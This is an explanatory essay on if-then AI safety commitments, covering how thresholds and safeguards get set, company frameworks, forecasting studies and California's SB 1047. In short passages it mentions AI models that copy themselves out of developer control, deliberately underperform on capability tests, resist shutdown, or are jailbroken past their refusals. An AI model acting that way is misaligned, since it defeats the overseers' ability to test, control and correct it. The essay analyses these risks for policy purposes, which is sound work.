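# How disputes over AI risk reappear in the choice of thresholds and safeguards

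## What is a conditional AI safety commitment, and why did it seem to get round the dispute over AI risk?

A conditional AI safety commitment, more often called an if-then commitment, is a promise or rule that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay the model if they are not. Companies can make such promises voluntarily, and governments can turn them into law. The capabilities are those that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as guiding an amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts these commitments as a key part of safety frameworks, the published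 policies in which developers of the most capable models explain how they will handle severe risks.

If-then commitments developed amid a dispute over AI risk. Some people think catastrophic risk from advanced AI is high or near, and a number of them want a moratorium on further development. Others think the risk is low or remote, and expect early rules to burden a useful technology for very little benefit. We can call the two groups "pessimists" and "optimists", though both are matters of degree and many people fall in between. If-then commitments seemed to let people make policy without first settling this dispute, since nobody who signs one has to say when dangerous AI will arrive, or whether it will. But the dispute may return as soon as someone has to specify what threshold triggers the commitment and how much safeguarding is enough.

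### How a commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. His example was the risk that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise and fewer still would want to use it to kill, so a model that could advise anybody would greatly increase the number of people able to kill with such weapons. He thought the best models of 2024 probably could not replace an expert in this way.

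The "if" half needs a tripwire, the capability that triggers the commitment. In the example, a model reaches the tripwire when its interactive advice would give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky specifies that the actor has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep relevant expertise, and suggests that a "substantial" chance might mean anything above 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers estimates of the losses from Covid-19 as a reference point.

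Someone then has to find out whether a given model is at the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and a control group everything except the model, ask both to make the weapon, and compare how often they succeed. Nobody can run that experiment because it would risk producing a real weapon. Developers can instead have participants do laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, as most of them were doing in 2024. These questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence, and is mostly a reason to investigate further. A commitment can also include a buffer, so that the "then" half applies when tests suggest the tripwire is close.

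The "then" half of the example has two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Both are needed because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. To check the first safeguard, a developer can bring in a red team, a group that tries to extract the forbidden advice and approves the model only if the attempt fails.

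If the safeguards are missing, the developer does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can meet both conditions. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing further development once warning signs appear. He also allows voluntary commitments to include an exception that lets a developer continue if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building something more capable. That exception became relevant in Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy.

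### Kinds of threshold, and who adopted them

Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do. A compute threshold is defined by the amount of computation used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A risk threshold is defined by a level of expected harm, such as a yearly probability of a catastrophe of a given size.

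Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. Everyone in the dispute is ultimately concerned with risk, but it is very hard to estimate reliably, so most if-then commitments use capabilities as a stand-in. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for separate purposes. For example, one might trigger closer scrutiny and another a pause. They also generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

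Companies have mostly set their own conditional safety commitments. In September 2023 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, argued publicly for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. That October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, attach mitigations to each, and be ready to pause if the mitigations are not in place. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

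These early policies had a similar structure but different rules. OpenAI graded capabilities from "low" to "critical", and allowed deployment only if safeguards brought the remaining risk to "medium" or below. Anthropic defined safety levels that became stricter as capabilities grew. Google DeepMind listed critical capabilities and a range of safeguards but, as Karnofsky notes, the first version of its policy did not match safeguards to capabilities, and left the company to decide case by case.

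The conditional commitment reached its widest audience in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that the UK and South Korea hosted. Sixteen companies signed the commitments listed in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI from Europe, G42 from the Middle East and Zhipu.ai from Asia among the first signatories. Signatories without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

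Under the Seoul text, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it will keep risks below them. If no mitigation can do so, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. This is a strong commitment for sixteen competitors to sign, but the text does not define which risks are intolerable or what counts as adequate mitigation. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", so the companies could all sign without agreeing on a single threshold.

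### The bargain

METR openly designed its proposal to appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want something like a moratorium, and to people who think it is too early to worry and that developers must build more advanced systems to understand the threats. It argued that tying further scaling to concrete tests makes sense under either view, because development should halt where dangerous capabilities turn up and continue where the fears were overblown. It added in parentheses that this holds if the evaluations are accurate enough.

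Karnofsky described the same bargain as "an appealing compromise" and spelled out what each party expects to get. Someone who thinks the weapons-advice capability could emerge imminently expects the commitment to produce important safeguards soon. Someone who thinks it will take a very long time, or never come, expects to pay for little beyond running the tests. It works a bit like a bet, in that both can think they have a good deal because they disagree about the future. (A bet also needs both people to accept the same rule for who has won, and here that is the harder part.)

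An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, went further and called if-then commitments "worldview-agnostic". It appeared when critics of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 were calling for "evidence-based policy", often implying that lawmakers should leave catastrophic risks alone until there was evidence of them. The article replied that nobody wants to gather that evidence by living through a catastrophe, and proposed if-then commitments instead. Under these commitments, companies need only make a plan and keep testing until tests show a dangerous capability, and only then do restrictions apply. The article argued that this lets people "bypass debates about if or when certain capabilities will arise" and go straight to deciding what to do if they arise.

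This seems right as a claim about timing. Two people can disagree by decades about when a capability will arrive and still agree on what should happen when it does. But the same article calls it premature to write particular if-then commitments into law, because too little is known about which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and how to mitigate them. It favors a law that requires companies to make commitments and keep them, with guidance on the content. So the article sets aside the debate over when a capability will arrive, but leaves unsettled which capabilities should trigger a commitment and what companies should then do.

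A closely related argument came out of the 2023 debate over whether to pause AI development. Supporters of a conditional pause wanted regulation that would stop capability improvements once a model reached a set level of risk on fairly standardised tests. Under their proposal, work could resume only when the developer had given enough evidence that the harm would not occur. One example of a trigger was a model completing 80% of the subtasks involved in replicating itself autonomously, with 80% reliability.

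They preferred this to an immediate, unconditional pause partly because a later pause gives safety researchers more powerful models to study. It may well last longer too, since clearer evidence of danger should strengthen the will to stop. A conditional commitment is also easier to introduce because nobody has to give up something they are already doing. Above all, it could win much wider support. Most people can accept that nobody should build an AI system that would be very dangerous, but people would still have to decide when a system counts as plausibly that dangerous.

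A conditional commitment leaves most of the problem unsolved, though. Supporters say that opposition shrinks as the condition becomes less restrictive and more obviously tied to harm. Yet they answered the worry that a conditional pause might come too late by saying that regulators could choose a very cautious trigger, such as a model passing ten of METR's test tasks. Each point is reasonable on its own, but a more cautious trigger gains safety margin by giving up some of the broad support, so whoever sets the threshold still has to decide how worried to be. Some critics agreed with pausing at the last moment that was still likely to be safe, but did not see why that moment hadn't already come.

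### The relocation argument

The resulting objection, the relocation argument, has no standard statement, so this version combines remarks by several writers. An if-then commitment requires nothing definite until someone sets the threshold and decides which safeguards are sufficient. Both choices depend on how likely and how near one thinks catastrophe is, so pessimists will tend to want low thresholds and demanding safeguards, and optimists high thresholds and lighter safeguards, for much the same reasons they disagreed before. The commitment therefore doesn't postpone the dispute but turns it into one about where to set the threshold and which safeguards are enough.

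A pessimist can use the if-then form to argue for a pause, as *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* does. It lists triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as an AI exhibiting what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and that AI companies should pause because nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate. An optimist could accept the if-then form and still reject every step of this argument, by saying that the triggers were poor, that "nearly" doesn't count, or that existing safeguards are good enough. The list was also drawn up with hindsight, so people in 2020 might have chosen different triggers.

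Chris Painter, whom METR credits with helping to frame its original proposal, approaches the same difficulty from the developer's side. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, he puts the core question of a safety framework roughly like this: which capabilities could you see from your models that you believe, today, you are unprepared to handle safely? The answer depends on a developer's judgement of its own readiness, so two companies with identical test results could answer differently, and a confident company will tend to set its threshold at a higher level of capability.

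The old dispute can reappear just as much in the "then" half of the commitment. METR pointed out that some imaginable capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would call for protective measures far beyond anything available, and that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause in such a case. For a pessimist who thinks those capabilities are close, this comes close to the moratorium they already wanted, while an optimist expects the clause never to apply. Both can sign it, but their disagreement will return when one of them thinks a model has crossed the line.

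Conditional commitments still have some value. An optimist who signs one concedes that some test result would justify stopping, which many had not conceded before, and the parties can revise the conditions later. But Karnofsky himself presented the conditions as unsettled. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he doubted that the framework could be conservative enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, and noted that others think it will never be useful to weigh costs and benefits in advance. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping", and among its "huge open questions" he listed how big the risks are, how to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, and how to determine whether the safeguards are sufficient.

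## Which parts of the dispute does agreeing on a condition leave open?

How much the relocation argument matters depends on what optimists and pessimists disagree about besides when a dangerous capability will arrive. One way to find out which disagreements a condition removes is to separate their beliefs, write down how each affects the decision, and see which no longer affect it once both sides accept the condition.

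### Five beliefs and two rules

An optimist and a pessimist can differ over at least five things:

- the date when a model with the capability arrives;
- *p*, the probability that such a model causes a catastrophe if its developer releases it without safeguards;
- *L*, the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- *e*, the fraction of the risk that safeguards remove, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect);
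- the price of caution, which is *C* for the safeguards themselves and *B* for the benefits people forgo if the developer holds the model back.

Without safeguards, the expected loss from the model is p·L. Safeguards remove a fraction e of that loss, so they save p·e·L and cost C. This gives a safeguard rule:

Require safeguards when p·e·L > C.

Even with safeguards, an expected loss of p·(1−e)·L remains, which is the residual risk. The developer could avoid it by holding the model back until better safeguards exist, but that costs B. This gives a deployment rule:

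Allow deployment with safeguards when p·(1−e)·L < B.

Both rules are ordinary cost-benefit analysis and simplify a lot. They put a money value on catastrophe, treat a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a small loss that is certain, and assume that a delay removes the residual risk for as long as the delay lasts. Many pessimists would object to pricing human extinction at all, but they would still need a view of how likely the harm is and how well the safeguards work.

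Neither rule includes the arrival date, because both start from a model that already has the capability. So someone who expects that model in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can adopt the same rules if they agree on everything else. They may still disagree about p, L and e, which affect both rules, about C, which affects the safeguard rule, or about B, which affects the deployment rule.

The date when the capability arrives still matters somewhat after people agree on a condition. If it arrives early, researchers will have had less time to develop safeguards, so the safeguards may be less effective. Somebody also has to pay for that research in advance, and an optimist who expects the capability in 2060 has little reason to pay now.

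### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (L), safeguards cost $1 billion (C) and remove 80% of the risk (e = 0.8), and holding a model back forgoes $2 billion (B). The optimist and the pessimist agree on these numbers, so under the safeguard rule both want safeguards once p exceeds C/(e·L) = 0.00125, or one in 800.

They disagree only about p. There are four capability levels, and at each one the optimist's p is a tenth of the pessimist's.

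| Capability level | Pessimist's p | Pessimist's decision | Optimist's p | Optimist's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | Deploy without safeguards | 0.00002 | Deploy without safeguards |
| 2 | 0.002 | Deploy with safeguards | 0.0002 | Deploy without safeguards |
| 3 | 0.02 | Hold back until safeguards improve | 0.002 | Deploy with safeguards |
| 4 | 0.2 | Hold back until safeguards improve | 0.02 | Hold back until safeguards improve |

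The pessimist puts the threshold at level 2 and the optimist at level 3, although both follow the same rule and agree on every cost.

At level 3 both want safeguards but disagree about whether the safeguards are enough. The pessimist calculates a residual loss of $4 billion, which is more than the $2 billion that delay would cost. The optimist calculates $0.4 billion and would deploy. The pessimist needs e to be at least 0.9, the point where the residual loss falls to $2 billion and deployment breaks even. At level 4 both want to hold the model back, but the optimist would release it once e passed 0.9, while the pessimist would wait for 0.99.

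The tenfold disagreement about p produces different thresholds here because p also rises tenfold from each level to the next. If the pessimist's p instead jumped from 0.00002 to 0.02 in a single step, the optimist's would jump from 0.000002 to 0.002, and both would put the threshold at that step. So an if-then commitment works best for capabilities that take a model from nearly harmless to clearly dangerous with little in between.

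A disagreement about L has the same effect as one about p, because both rules depend only on the product of p and L. Suppose instead that they agree on a higher L, with a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The trigger falls to a p of 0.0000125, and both now want safeguards from level 1. But their estimates of the residual loss at that level are again $4 billion and $0.4 billion, so they agree on the threshold and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

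The example also makes p look more definite than it is. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, treats ignorance rather than randomness as the main form of uncertainty in AI risk. It illustrates the difference with a die that you know has a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. You might reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked how plausible it is that one could.

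An optimist and a pessimist might likewise agree on the evidence but quote opposite ends of the range it allows. If the evidence shows only that p lies between 0.0002 and 0.002 at level 2, the trigger of 0.00125 falls inside that range. Nobody can then apply the safeguard rule until someone decides which end to act on.

### How much evidence counts as crossing the threshold?

So far we have assumed that the optimist and the pessimist know which level a model is at. In practice they have only test results, which can leave a lot of doubt, as Karnofsky's weapons-adviser example showed.

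Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

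In the invented example, suppose the optimist and the pessimist have compromised on level 3 as the capability threshold. A new model is either at level 3 or harmless, and q is the probability, given the test results, that it is at level 3. Safeguards cost C either way but help only if the model is at level 3, so they are worth having when q·p·e·L > C. At level 3, p·e·L is $16 billion for the pessimist, who will want safeguards once q passes about 6%, and $1.6 billion for the optimist, who will want them only once q passes 62.5%.

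Suppose the tests put q at 30%, and both accept that figure. The pessimist will say the developer should treat the threshold as crossed, and the optimist will say nobody has shown that yet. They signed the same commitment and read the same test report, and each is being reasonable given their own estimate of the danger. The commitment could state the required q in advance, but they would have to agree on it, and their preferred values differ by a factor of ten for the same reason.

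Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. An AI evaluator could likewise report q and let a regulator or a company's board decide what to do. This division of labour seems sensible, but somebody still has to make the decision.

The evaluator's own values may also be hard to keep out of q. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face the same trade-off between errors much earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting those slides as tumours makes overstating the danger more likely, while not counting them makes understating it more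 likely.

Someone grading a model's answers about pathogens has borderline cases too, and must decide how hard to try to get the model's best performance before concluding that it can't do something. If the optimist and the pessimist each ran their own tests, they might not get the same q.

### Why vague wording passes the dispute on

Commitments mostly use words to describe the capability level, the standard of proof and the required effectiveness of the safeguards, though they could in principle use numbers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, set one threshold at the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining or using weapons of mass destruction. To show that its safeguards were good enough, Anthropic needed red teams to find that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that greatly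 increased their ability to do harm. Someone has to decide what these words mean for a particular model.

The LeCun test is a thought experiment named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long been dismissive of fears about AI catastrophe. In it, a rival developer adopts an exact copy of your safety framework as binding policy, then puts someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If you wrote the framework well, you should still expect the rival to behave safely, or at least expect any failure to be visible enough for outsiders to hold the rival to account. As of late 2024, nobody seemed to know how to write a framework that passed this test without being extremely conservative.

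The two rules help to explain why it is so hard. The person in charge has to turn "significantly" into a decision, and can only do that by using some estimate of p, L and e. In the invented example, a policy requiring safeguards at a "significant" level of risk means level 2 if the pessimist applies it and level 3 if the optimist does. A policy requiring "adequate" safeguards at level 3 means 90% effectiveness or 80%. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. (The test works in the other direction too. An optimistic developer should worry about what its framework would require if a committed pessimist took over.)

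A fixed numerical threshold would leave much less to interpret. But nobody knows exactly where the danger starts, so a threshold that is safe no matter who applies it would have to be very low, too low for the optimist to sign. The vague wording helps both sides sign because it leaves the decision to whoever applies the policy later. Outside auditors might make the wording harder to stretch, but both sides would have to trust the auditors' judgement.

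### How much of the real dispute is about timing?

None of this shows how much optimists and pessimists disagree about p, L and e. They may disagree mostly about dates, in which case conditional commitments would settle most of the dispute. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2025 they published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

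The organisers recruited eleven optimists, whom they called "skeptics", and eleven pessimists, whom they called "concerned". The skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two domain experts, all of whom had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

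Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median optimist spent 80 hours on this and the median pessimist 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe and would mostly be known by 2030. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

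The groups barely changed their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The optimists' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the pessimists' from 25% to 20%. Three of the six pessimists who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, rather than to anything they had heard from the optimists. Poor communication doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments quite well.

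Rosenberg and colleagues had described what a dispute about timing alone would look like. Suppose two groups disagree about how soon AI will be able to write code to improve itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Once both assume that AI has this ability, they should agree about the risk. A conditional commitment would settle the dispute only if the groups agreed in this way. The table shows the median forecasts for four of the conditions participants considered.

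| Condition, by 2030 | Chance that it happens: pessimists / optimists | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: pessimists / optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| AI independently writes and deploys new AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% |
| AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% |
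| Experts whom the pessimists choose agree on a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |

In each of these cases, the groups still disagreed by a factor of more than ten even assuming the condition had been met. AI that writes AI is close to the researchers' own example of a timing dispute. The optimists did think it less likely to happen by 2030, but they also thought it would be far less dangerous if it did.

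The condition about self-replicating AI is the closest to a real capability threshold, and the researchers had METR in mind as the evaluator. When the two groups assumed the condition was met, the optimists' median rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the pessimists' stayed at 25%. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 25, but the difference in percentage points hardly changed. The ratio probably matters more for placing a threshold. If danger rose tenfold with each capability level, as in the invented example, the two groups' thresholds would be about 2.4 levels apart at a ratio of 250 and about 1.4 levels apart at a ratio of 25. On this rough measure, agreeing on the condition removes about two-fifths of the disagreement.

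This was also the crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found most likely to bring the groups together, though mainly because pessimists would become less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. They worked through one typical pair, an optimist at 0.2% and a pessimist at 22.9%. The gap of 22.7 percentage points between them would narrow to 19.2 if evaluators found nothing. It would widen to 30.3 if evaluators found the capabilities, because the pessimist would become much more worried and the optimist hardly at all. A conditional commitment requires new safeguards only when someone finds the capability, and in that case this pair would disagree more than before.

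Other forecasts suggest that part of the dispute is about timing. The median pessimist gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or some other very bad outcome within the next thousand years, fairly close to the median optimist's 30%. But the pessimists put nearly all of that probability before 2100, while the optimists put most of it later. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median pessimist said 2045 and the median optimist said 2450.

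So the groups do disagree about when things will go wrong. But that is different from disagreeing about when the capability will arrive. Both groups thought "powerful AI", which outperforms humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, was very likely by 2100: 90% for the optimists and 88% for the pessimists. If we assume that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. This comes to about 0.13% for the optimists and 23% for the pessimists, so the gap is as wide as before. (The calculation is crude. The figures are medians from separate questions, and two people who both expect powerful AI by 2100 could still disagree by decades about when.)

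The optimists expected much of the delay to come after powerful AI arrives, because some important tasks would still require humans, robotics would progress slowly, and the technology would take a long time to come into wide use. These beliefs still matter under a capability threshold. They are reasons to think that a model with the capability would do little harm for a long time, which lowers p in the two rules.

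Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of the disagreement, and only one was how long it would take for AI to far surpass humans. The others were how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger. The disputes over goals and the difficulty of killing everyone affect p and L, and society's response is partly a matter of e.

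The condition about aligning AI suggests that the groups would also struggle to agree on safeguards. A theoretical solution that most careful experts accepted would cut the pessimists' median estimate to 2% but would not change the optimists'. Part of the reason may be that the pessimists would choose the experts, and neither group had much faith in the other's analysis. The groups would find it hard to agree that a safeguard is sufficient if they could not agree on whose approval counts.

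The participants also had trouble with vague wording. One optimist pointed out that a model might meet the condition about self-replicating AI "only barely". Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may have affected what they imagined when told to assume that a condition had been met. If the condition was that an AI had resisted being shut down, a pessimist might picture a system defying powerful governments, while an optimist might picture something harmless that technically satisfied the definition. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from people imagining different events, which people who sign a commitment can also do.

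Several features of this experiment limit how far its results generalise. It had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed so strongly, so less extreme optimists and pessimists may well find more common ground. The forecasts date from just after the release of GPT-4. They also reflect whatever safeguards and political responses the participants expected, so they are not clean estimates of p.

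Most importantly, the main question was about existential catastrophe, while actual commitments often concern misuse, such as terrorists using a model to make weapons. The two groups disagreed less about misuse. The optimists' median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, against 12% for the other group, a factor of 600. For humans using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a factor of about 17. The optimists' median was higher than the other group's, at 4% against 2%, on whether misuse would cause a large fall in human well-being.

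People can also disagree widely about probability without disagreeing much about policy. One of the optimists saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". A very large L has this effect in the invented example. People who think like this could easily agree that a dangerous model needs safeguards, and would probably disagree instead about how good the safeguards have to be.

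### A strong and a weak version of the relocation argument

The relocation argument can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, conditional commitments gain nothing, because optimists and pessimists will disagree just as much about thresholds and safeguards as they did about AI risk in general. On the weak reading, a commitment sets aside only the disagreement about when a capability will arrive.

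The strong version seems wrong, because people who disagree only about the arrival date still have a real dispute over whether to impose restrictions now, and a conditional commitment resolves nearly all of it. Even the optimists in the adversarial collaboration, who disagreed about much more than dates, became ten times as worried when they assumed that evaluators had found dangerous capabilities.

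The weak version fits the evidence much better, but "timing" can mean two things. People can disagree about when a capability will arrive and about how quickly more dangerous ones will follow. Agreeing on a condition sets aside only the disagreement about arrival. If more dangerous capabilities follow quickly, the threshold needs a bigger safety margin, so whoever sets it has to judge how fast AI will improve after the threshold is reached.

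Early in the 2023 debate over a conditional pause, one critic accepted the idea in principle but thought the time to pause had already come. He attributed the disagreement mainly to different views of how fast AI would advance. He thought AI that could do all human cognitive work would probably take only about 3 to 300 times as much training computation as AI that could automate a fifth of it.

A defender of the proposal replied that speed was irrelevant. A conditional pause would fail if a model copied itself out of the developer's control before deployment, or deliberately did badly on the tests. He thought the chance that a model could do either before models could pass ten of METR's twelve test tasks was negligible, so he preferred to pause at that point rather than immediately. He would even have set the threshold somewhat higher.

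The critic then argued that even if the tests worked perfectly, the pause could still come too late, because better algorithms could soon let another developer, or hobbyists modifying a released model, reach the same capability with less computation. A larger safety margin would help, but the critic asked how anyone could be sure that a test with the right margin wouldn't have triggered a pause already. The defender answered that regulators could keep monitoring the strongest models during the pause and tighten the rules if necessary, and that an unconditional pause would face the same problem. The critic still preferred an unconditional pause for its larger margin.

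The critic and the defender both accepted the conditional form, but their original disagreement became one about how large the margin should be. As the defender said, they roughly agreed on actions, if not on beliefs. The critic was probably willing to accept a carefully designed conditional pause, but only if the people running it understood the case for expecting very rapid progress well enough to argue it themselves.

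## Why did the fight over California's SB 1047 turn on what it covered and how much safety it required?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have written an if-then commitment into California law, but only for the very largest models, which it called "covered models". Their developers would have had to adopt a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Wiener said the bill would codify promises that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

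The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. By then it had gone through twelve versions (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024).

The catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent changed fairly little. They were a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, similar damage by an AI acting on its own, and anything comparably grave. Lawmakers made bigger changes to which models the bill covered and how sure a developer had to be that a model was safe.

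| Version (2024) | New models covered | What the developer had to show | Who could move the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | That it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability; otherwise it needed safeguards | The legislature |
| June 5 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability; otherwise it needed safeguards | The legislature |
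| June 20 | As on June 5 | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, with no exemption | A new state division from 2027, for the FLOP lines only |
| August 22 | As on June 5 | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | A state agency from 2027, for the FLOP lines only |

### Which models the bill covered

The bill had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP from the start. Benesch, a law firm, summarised the February text as covering models trained with more than that amount "in 2024". The largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

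Wiener gave his reasons in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for an April hearing. Safety tests suggested that existing models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs that much larger ones might have them. He claimed only that nobody could rule out danger from a 10^26 model without testing it. The number also matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

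The bill's early text also covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer could reasonably expect it to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained above that threshold. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed threshold alone would miss a model that reached the same performance with less computation.

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected to both parts. It complained that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice, that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that size was the wrong measure because a small model could be riskier than a large one. The committee agreed that the performance clause was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

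Both complaints are reasonable, but they call for opposite changes. Developers know exactly whether a fixed number covers them, but it misses small, capable models. A performance clause covers many of those models, but developers then have to guess how someone else will apply it.

By June 5 the bill had dropped its performance clause and added a cost test. It now covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computation would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Wiener had been telling critics since April that the models he had in mind cost this much, so the test made his reassurance a legal condition. Inside Global Tech says the test was meant to exclude small companies. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, explains that without the test, small firms would have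 come under the bill over time as computing got cheaper.

The two tests began as nearly the same test, since training a model with 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million, as the law firm Foley noted. They come apart as prices fall. If the price of computation halves, a 10^26 model costs $50 million and the bill no longer covers it, so a developer has no duties until it passes 2×10^26. At a tenth of the original price, the line is at 10^27. (The bill also raised the dollar figure each year with inflation.)

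So the cost test would have gradually raised the threshold without anyone deciding to raise it. An optimist would probably welcome this, expecting the frontier models of 2024 to look harmless in a few years. A pessimist would worry, because a model trained with 10^26 operations doesn't become safer when it gets cheaper, and more people can afford to build one.

The bill needed a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. If one company builds a model and another alters it, the law has to specify who is responsible. Under the May 16 version, as Brookings points out, a developer could alter somebody else's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. The June 5 version treated the altered model as a new one if the fine-tuning used more than 25% as much computation as the original training. Two weeks later, the Assembly's privacy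 committee replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 FLOP.

The bill would make a model's original developer answer for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third as much computation as the original training. In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wasn't sure that any developer could do this. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

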